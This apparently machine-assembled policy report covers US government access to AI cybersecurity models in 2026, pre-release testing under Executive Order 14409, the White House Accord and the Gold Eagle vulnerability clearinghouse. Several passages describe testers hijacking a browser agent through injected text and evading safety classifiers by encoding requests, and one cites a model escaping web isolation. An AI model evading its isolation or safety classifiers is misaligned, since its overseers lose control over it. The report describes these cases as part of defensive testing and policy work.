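On April 21, OpenAI demonstrated an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff in Washington. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI was also working to get state governments access, and that week it began briefing Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

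In June, OpenAI let security vendors build its trusted-access model into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Approved organizations had previously used OpenAI's cyber models mainly on systems they owned or had permission to test. Access through a vendor could help a small agency more than direct access, because the vendor supplies people who know what to do with the results.

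OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In September it limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). On November 5 it introduced a specialized successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as better at finding and fixing flaws and trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

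### Which agencies got Mythos Preview, and when

Most of what is known about agencies' access to Mythos Preview comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. On April 21, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* cited two such sources as saying that CISA did not have the model although other agencies did. NSA was using it, and Commerce's CAISI was reportedly testing it, which is evaluation rather than defense. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

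NSA's access was surprising because NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. CISA's lack of access has no confirmed explanation. Axios pointed to turmoil at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, but could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed the agency down.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, and Treasury was also negotiating. Outsiders had trouble learning how the talks were going. In a June 2 letter, Senator Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, was still asking whether Treasury had access to frontier models with advanced cyber abilities.

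Technology leaders at civilian agencies said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks, according to unnamed people cited in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A day later, on June 11, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA scan other agencies' networks with the model.

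CISA may have had full access to Mythos Preview by mid-June. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, published on June 17, cited two unnamed people, one of them a US official. The official said that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, and that the National Cyber Director's office had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. CISA did not respond to a request for comment.

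Before CISA scans another agency's systems, someone has to decide which systems it may examine, who sees the results and who pays for repairs. While these parameters are missing, an agency's technology chief could reasonably hesitate to hand over source code.

The June 12 export controls applied to Mythos 5, but CISA had received its predecessor. Parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta reported on June 24 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). By June 26 the government had agreed to let Anthropic restore Mythos for select organizations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

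### What section 2(c) asks of CISA

While CISA was waiting for its own access, the president told it to help others. Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave CISA 30 days, until July 2, to issue binding directives and other guidance. These had to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and expand federal programs that improve AI-based defensive tools. They also had to "facilitate access" to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

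Section 2(c) gives CISA wide discretion but little leverage. CISA can direct a civilian agency to protect its systems, but it cannot use the section to make a lab supply a model or a hospital accept one. The order also provides no new money. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework in which developers and the government jointly choose early users of covered models. A utility that wants a restricted model may have a better chance through that framework, provided the lab agrees.

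There is little public evidence of what CISA has delivered. Its reported scanning of government code, described below, would serve the first aim, but there is little public sign that CISA itself has arranged access to a covered frontier model for a rural hospital or a community bank.

On September 10, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the General Services Administration. Federal agencies pay no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and half the usual price for usage. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments and promised more support and access for their cyber defenders. The discount lowers costs, but it applies to a general product and does not by itself give a county access to a restricted model. A privately owned rural hospital or community bank would not be covered by the offer.

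### What agencies have found

CISA has been using Anthropic's Mythos to search government code repositories for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could use, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Stanciuc (2026), who recounted the report on July 7 in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, points out that almost nothing about the work is on the record. Outsiders cannot judge whether it has made federal systems safer without knowing the number of flaws, their severity and how many of them agencies have fixed.

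At a Senate hearing on June 11, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Listeners at the hearing had no way to check Warner's claim. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) was an open hearing on innovation and affordability. Its four listed witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, and none came from NSA. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him to support his argument for mandatory testing of models before release.

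A US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account on condition of anonymity, which SecurityWeek carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. The model identified certain flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, the official said, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

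The two accounts differ greatly. The Next Web (2026) also stressed that nobody had claimed a real system was compromised, and that the AP's account relied on a single official. The public does not know which systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were, whether Mythos had the source code, or how much people helped it.

Those conditions could completely change what the result means. The Economist's Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in an article, later wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports his view that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". By then, social media users had turned the quotation into a false claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

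More than 100 security specialists, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, also doubted that Mythos was so exceptional. In a letter asking the government to lift the June export controls, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, but many of them regularly used competing models for security audits.

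The tests are still worth taking seriously because, even on the cautious account, a model quickly found real weaknesses in systems that the government guards closely. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) explains that AI can speed up the discovery of flaws in old and custom-built systems, where owners can't easily repair them. IANS advisers recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and improving detection now, while planning the slower upgrades.

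Private users of Mythos have published more about using it than the agencies have. One analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spanning 138 repositories, in 12 days. The company said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Some of the organizations with early access together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Mythos, and its customers, and the total includes both serious and minor flaws. Among governments, Alberta has published more about scanning its own code than CISA or NSA has.

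### Narrow or wide access

Anthropic argues that narrow access gives the makers of widely used software a head start before other labs catch up. A short list of users is also easier to vet and monitor. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that no lab it knew of yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, and Amazon's researchers soon found a way around the model's safeguards.

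Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. If thousands more organizations scan the same software, many will find the same flaws and send duplicate reports to its few maintainers.

The argument for wider access is that attackers don't limit themselves to large companies. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that "responsible, trusted access" was better than restricting advanced abilities to a very small group (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said local water utilities were among those who would benefit. OpenAI had a commercial reason to say this while its rival's model was withheld from the public. But Anthropic agreed that access should eventually widen, writing in June that hundreds of thousands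 of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

The strongest argument against the original list is that it left out CISA. Infrastructure operators have often looked to CISA for warnings and advice on what to fix first. In April it had to advise them about a model it couldn't use, while some of those operators could. Including one more federal agency would have added little to the risk of misuse.

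The argument for giving every small utility its own access is weaker. Most of a utility's software comes from vendors, and a utility with two technicians needs patches and someone to install them more than it needs a list of flaws. Wider access helps most when an organization has written its own code and has people to fix it, as many federal and state agencies do.

Limiting a model to a short list of approved users doesn't guarantee that others won't gain access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. If the report is right, the vendor's weak security undid some of the benefit of careful vetting.

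### Access in December 2026

Anthropic widened access in steps. In August, it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Access tiers followed in October, and on November 30 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud.

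This was the first time any Mythos model had been available in GovCloud. Agencies that keep their code there had waited almost eight months after the launch of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, GovCloud is also the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work that falls under ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. The offer also includes two less powerful models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

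To get access, an account administrator still has to apply to the Cyber Verification Program and link the agency's AWS account. Access to Mythos on a cloud provider starts about five business days after approval. The agency also has to issue its own authority to operate.

Anthropic and AWS seem to describe different rules for Bedrock. Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged traffic, which the program requires by default, so it limits the program on Bedrock to customers exempt from data retention. But AWS's guide describes AWS staff reading flagged traffic from Fable, and the GovCloud announcement invites public-sector teams in general to apply. An agency should ask both companies which rule applies to it before planning a scan.

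The offer may be of little use to the Pentagon because its supply chain designation under the 2018 act is still in effect. NSA's position is less clear, because it used Mythos even after the Pentagon, its parent department, made the designation.

From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access too, and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. Many federal employees already log in with smart cards that resist phishing. A town's water department is less likely to have them, so it may have to improve its security before it can use Mythos to look for flaws.

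## Government testing of models before release

A lab can let government specialists examine a new model before deciding who else may use it. Until June 2026, this testing took place under voluntary agreements between labs and the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 added a second arrangement in which NSA has the central role. The White House has not published the rules for this arrangement.

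### What testers receive and what they give back

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Labs often give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. If the ordinary version refuses to write an exploit, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to write one or its safeguards prevented it. Testing a version with the safeguards removed shows whether the model has the ability, and what a criminal could get from a successful jailbreak.

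Testing the safeguards takes different materials. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, prototypes of its classifiers, documents on how they worked, and the scores they assigned to each request. The scores help a lot because a slight drop shows that new wording is closer to getting through, even if the request is still blocked, and testers would otherwise have to guess what to try next.

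Testers also need access to the lab's engineers and a lot of computing power. A model may work on a single simulated attack for hours, and testers have to repeat the attempt many times to learn how often it succeeds.

The lab gets back a list of weaknesses, ideally with enough detail to reproduce them. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and took control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found these flaws after its release, so products tested before release still need testing afterward.

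After government testers hid harmful requests from Anthropic's classifiers by encoding them, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system rather than just patching the flaw. CAISI has since also tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

### Two published tests

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release and published the results in December 2024. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 45% of them, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

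By April 2026 the British institute needed much harder tests. In one, Claude Mythos Preview had to take full control of a simulated company network through a 32-step attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can link many steps together without help, but weak evidence that it could take over a well-defended company's network. Officials also can't use it to judge whether a release would be wise, since that depends on the safeguards and on how much defenders would gain.

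### Section 3 of the order, step by step

By early May, the White House was planning something larger than CAISI's agreements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block their release. Section 3 of the June 2 order largely follows that idea.

First, the order gives Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. Secrecy is useful because a lab could train its model to do well or badly on questions it knew. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a lab may learn its model's score but isn't entitled to it.

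Second, the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI labs for money. Adding an assessor would slow a review that is supposed to take only a month.

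Third, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order counts the 30 days back from the day the first outside partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If those partners then test the model for a month, the public could wait two months.

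Frontier models are valuable to thieves and competitors, so the order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab worried about leaks would need those protections in a contract.

Fourth, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's only criteria are promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish selection criteria, which would let a water utility or a hospital group find out whether it qualifies.

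The section ends with a disclaimer of mandatory licensing and of any "preclearance, or permitting requirement". In the Federal Register text, the disclaimer covers only "this section", so it doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, including export controls.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1. A White House official said the framework had been finished on time, according to The Next Web. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also declined to publish the framework itself, which is unclassified.

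Companies have seen more of the White House's AI model evaluation framework than the public has. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and on August 4 officials went through the text with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it was unclear even then whether the text was final.

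Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on which employees could use them.

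The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This leaves a large gap. Testing before release would arguably be more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because a lab can't recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can strip out its safeguards. However, many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to give them to NSA before release.

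It's also hard to tell which models have gone through the process. By early August the government had worked on at least three releases, according to Forlini. It dealt with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their launch, through the June export controls. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. All three cases came before the framework was due, so they show what labs agreed to informally, not how the finished process works.

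Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, released a coalition letter on September 9 calling on the president to make the AI review framework public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described the coalition as drawn from the left and right, and reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can plan their next releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

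As of September 10, the White House had still not published the text of its framework for testing AI models, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

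Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American labs might be unable to share models with the British institute, which has published some of the most detailed tests of them.

### Anthropic's commitments of June 30

On June 30, as it prepared to bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access, take part in joint research, provide computing power for the work, and help develop a common standard for jailbreaks.

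The computing that labs provide may matter most in practice. A public agency can't easily pay for hundreds of long runs on the most expensive models, and without them its results would rest on a handful of attempts. But a tester that relies on the lab for computing, as well as for the model and technical advice, is less independent than it looks, because the lab could limit testing it finds awkward by being slow to provide more computing.

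Anthropic can commit only itself, so a common standard would need other labs to adopt it. It made its promises when it badly needed the government's goodwill, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would offer under less pressure.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. The accord concerns the checks that labs run on themselves.

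*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the four parts of the one-page accord. Under the accord, each lab should have internal controls that track models' dangerous abilities (in biology, for instance), check whether models meet safety requirements, and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an outside auditor should verify that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

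The leading labs already had many such controls, but these had sometimes failed. Deutscher cites an OpenAI model that got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, before a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor could help because a documented control may not work against a capable model.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by that date how they will implement the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

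These requirements are modest. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January standards are the companies' own internal ones. The announced deadlines also don't require anyone to send an auditor's findings to CAISI or NSA, so the accord may produce a lot of safety information that government testers never see.

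*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

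### Voluntary testing or informal licensing

The system is formally voluntary. The order asks labs for access to their models, states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and sets no penalty for labs that refuse. A licensing system would make it illegal to release a model without approval, which section 3 does not do.

Some critics think the label is misleading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune (2026). He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Tech Policy Press argued in August that the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that labs probably complied because "resisting costs more than complying".

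Breaking Defense (2026) is partly right that companies cannot opt out of NSA's oversight. A lab can withhold an unreleased model from NSA, but the order requires NSA to run its benchmark whether or not any developer cooperates, and NSA could test a closed model as soon as it went on sale.

The June export controls are the critics' best evidence. Commerce showed that it could in effect take a model off the market within days of its release, using a power that the order's disclaimer doesn't cover. A lab planning a launch now has good reason to find out first whether officials object, even if nobody has threatened it. The government is also a large customer, and its dispute with Anthropic over the military's terms of use showed that it was willing to punish a supplier.

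Some evidence counts against the critics' claim. Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models to government testers in 2024, long before anyone used export controls this way, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows why a lab might want the help. No lab is known to have refused a review under the new framework and suffered for it. Such a case would be the clearest test of the claim, but outsiders might not learn of one because the framework is unpublished.

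The order is therefore voluntary as written, but labs may not be free to refuse in practice. Secrecy makes this worse because a lab may have to satisfy officials whose threshold is classified, whereas an applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The public can't see the threshold either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and supporters of both stricter and lighter regulation can agree with him.

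Congress could replace the arrangement with an open one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. The labs would probably have more formal obligations, but those obligations would be public.

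## How a software flaw found with AI reaches vendors and agencies

Officials who test a model learn what it can do, but they don't usually handle the flaws it finds in other people's software. Reports of those flaws go first to the software's maintainers, through a system much older than today's AI. An agency may hear about a flaw early, or only when the public does. In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, to help the older system handle the volume of reports.

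### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a cloud provider asks a hosted model to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Many products include the library, as do some of the provider's own services. According to the model's output, the library uses a length written inside each file without checking it. An attacker could write a false length, making the library store data beyond the memory set aside for it, and then run code on the victim's machine.

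| Step | Who knows about the flaw | Does the researcher have to tell a US agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The researcher and colleagues | No |
| Private report | The library's maintainers as well | No |
| CVE number | Whoever assigns the number as well | No, but CISA learns of the flaw if it assigns the number |
| Patch | Also any vendors that need time to update their own products | No |
| Publication | Everyone, including attackers | No, because the advisory is public |
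| Catalog of exploited flaws | Everyone, and they also learn that attackers are using the flaw | No, but CISA accepts nominations |

The cloud provider must still report incidents and unrepaired flaws in its own FedRAMP-certified services, but this duty doesn't require the researcher to send an agency the model's findings about the library.

The researcher first checks the model's claim, because a convincing report can still be wrong. Usually, the researcher runs the library on an isolated machine, gives it a file with a false length, and sees whether it fails as predicted. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

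Next, the researcher writes privately to the library's maintainers. Finders who need a go-between can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gives a good idea of what any maintainer needs to know. It asks for the affected version, how the flaw works, what an attacker needs before using it, what the attacker gains, and which tools the finder used. It also asks for a proof of concept (a small file or program that triggers the flaw) if possible.

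CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since 1988, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. In 2020, CERT/CC replaced its email-based process with VINCE, a web platform where the reporter, vendors and coordinators can discuss a case. CERT/CC considers stepping in when, for example, a vendor has not responded for about two weeks, or when a flaw affects several vendors or could cause nationwide damage. The hypothetical library would be a good candidate for CERT/CC's help because many vendors use it.

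CISA sponsors VINCE and has used it for its own disclosure program. But CISA scheduled a successor, VINCE-NT, for September 17, 2026, and all reports meant for CISA must go through the new platform after November 17. Reports sent through VINCE still go to CERT/CC.

If a vendor doesn't respond to a report, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if no patch exists, according to the agency's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. CERT/CC can also publish without the vendor's involvement. Early publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature, but it also helps attackers.

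The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw its own number so that a maintainer, a bank and a security scanner can all identify the same one. Many vendors can assign CVE numbers for their own software, and CISA assigns them for flaws reported to it. The number can come at any time during coordination, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides on CISA's process. It reveals little by itself, because the full record comes out with the advisory.

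CVE records vary in quality. A scanner can warn a hospital about the library only if the record identifies the affected software in a form the scanner can match. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were skeptical. They said that the plan didn't address software identifiers and that CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to judge progress.

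The maintainers write a patch that checks the length before using it, and the researcher tests whether the patch stops the attack. When CISA coordinates a case, its analyst asks the researcher to run this test when possible, and a testing lab can take over if the researcher or vendor doesn't cooperate.

Reaching everyone who has built the library into a product is often harder. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* explains that many commercial products rely on open-source code, but few companies document it. After attackers exploited the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA, companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software. Maintainers can warn the biggest vendors in advance so that they have updates ready, but every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

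On the agreed date, the maintainers release the patch and an advisory. Attackers can work backward from the patch to find the flaw, so everyone who uses the library has to install it quickly. With AI, attackers can write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

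If attackers use the flaw, CISA can add it to its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. A listing requires a CVE number, evidence of exploitation, and clear guidance on reducing the risk. A dangerous flaw stays out of the catalog until there is evidence of an attack, so defenders can't assume an unlisted flaw is safe.

### How Gold Eagle works

This process suits a researcher with one flaw. It works badly when models produce thousands of findings, many of them duplicates.

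Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, find and validate flaws, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches. The order specifies "voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, so a company that finds a flaw doesn't have to report it to the clearinghouse.

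The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14 and said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank software flaws. Treasury houses it, and CISA and the Department of War support it.

Early news reports confused Gold Eagle with VINCE. Some used the name "VINTS", and CyberScoop described VINCE as a new platform, though it had been running since 2020. According to K&L Gates, Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports in bulk and passes selected ones to VINCE, where coordinators contact the vendors. CISA's August 14 fact sheet is consistent with this account. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it describes Gold Eagle as software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting".

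Suppose the cloud provider had scanned 500 libraries instead of one and had 3,000 findings. It could submit them to Gold Eagle, which would first look for duplicates. These can be hard to spot because one report may describe a flaw by its cause and another by the crash it produces. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered three of its published totals on November 2, partly because many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

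The next step is to check that the remaining flaws are real and decide which matter most. A senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together to "triage, prioritize, and fix" validated flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that ranks flaws by urgency without using numerical scores.

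Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). From there, the 3,000 findings would follow much the same path as the single flaw, with a private report, a patch and an advisory. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle is meant to deliver validated information faster to software vendors, system operators and federal agencies.

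Vendors need the technical details to write patches, while operators mostly need the patch or a temporary way to protect themselves. Sending a water utility the details of an unpatched flaw could do more harm than good. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute findings without leaking them.

CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, so a researcher who has found one flaw has little reason to go through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The main descriptions of Gold Eagle predate CISA's planned move to VINCE-NT and don't cover how the clearinghouse will connect to the new platform.

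The government has said little about who takes part in Gold Eagle. Its July announcement credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies but named none of them. It didn't name a cloud provider either, although the large ones host the models and run a great deal of open-source code. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join. An official also said the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. But a lab can supply a model without sharing its own findings, so it's unclear whether Anthropic sends its findings to Gold Eagle.

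There is also little public evidence of results. In July, the White House did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired. By September, federal transit officials were urging local transit agencies to review the new service, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026). In an October interview for Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), CISA's Chris Butera discussed how Gold Eagle was coordinating the search for flaws. These activities don't show that any flaw was fixed sooner because of the program.

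Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling flaws. In the company's *Gold Eagle*, she suggests that organizations could better test a new program by measuring how many flaws get repaired, how long patches take and how often bugs come back, before and after the program starts. If nobody recorded those figures before July, it will be hard to tell what the Gold Eagle program changed.

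### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of those flaws. A defender who could reliably identify them could safely fix most of the others later.

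Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported from its own scanning of open-source software had no patch that it knew of. The company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. By May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects to their maintainers and knew of 97 that had been patched, according to a dashboard notice that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Anthropic called the 1,596 flaws "disclosed", meaning that it had told the maintainers about them, not the public.

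A later version of Anthropic's dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers directly and warned that these might include false positives. The company says independent human review is the step that limits how fast it can go.

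Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. For each one, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed them. The ledger lets outsiders count findings and follow their progress while the flaws are still secret.

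Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, across 113 software projects. It counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and said this made it doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of findings were real. The doubt is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw that someone has already reported. Stenberg's experience with curl is more direct evidence of false alarms, but it covers only five findings in one project.

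The low number of repairs is a bigger problem than the share of false alarms. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, compared with about 6% in May. Reports more than tripled between May and November, so maintainers were fixing more flaws but falling further behind.

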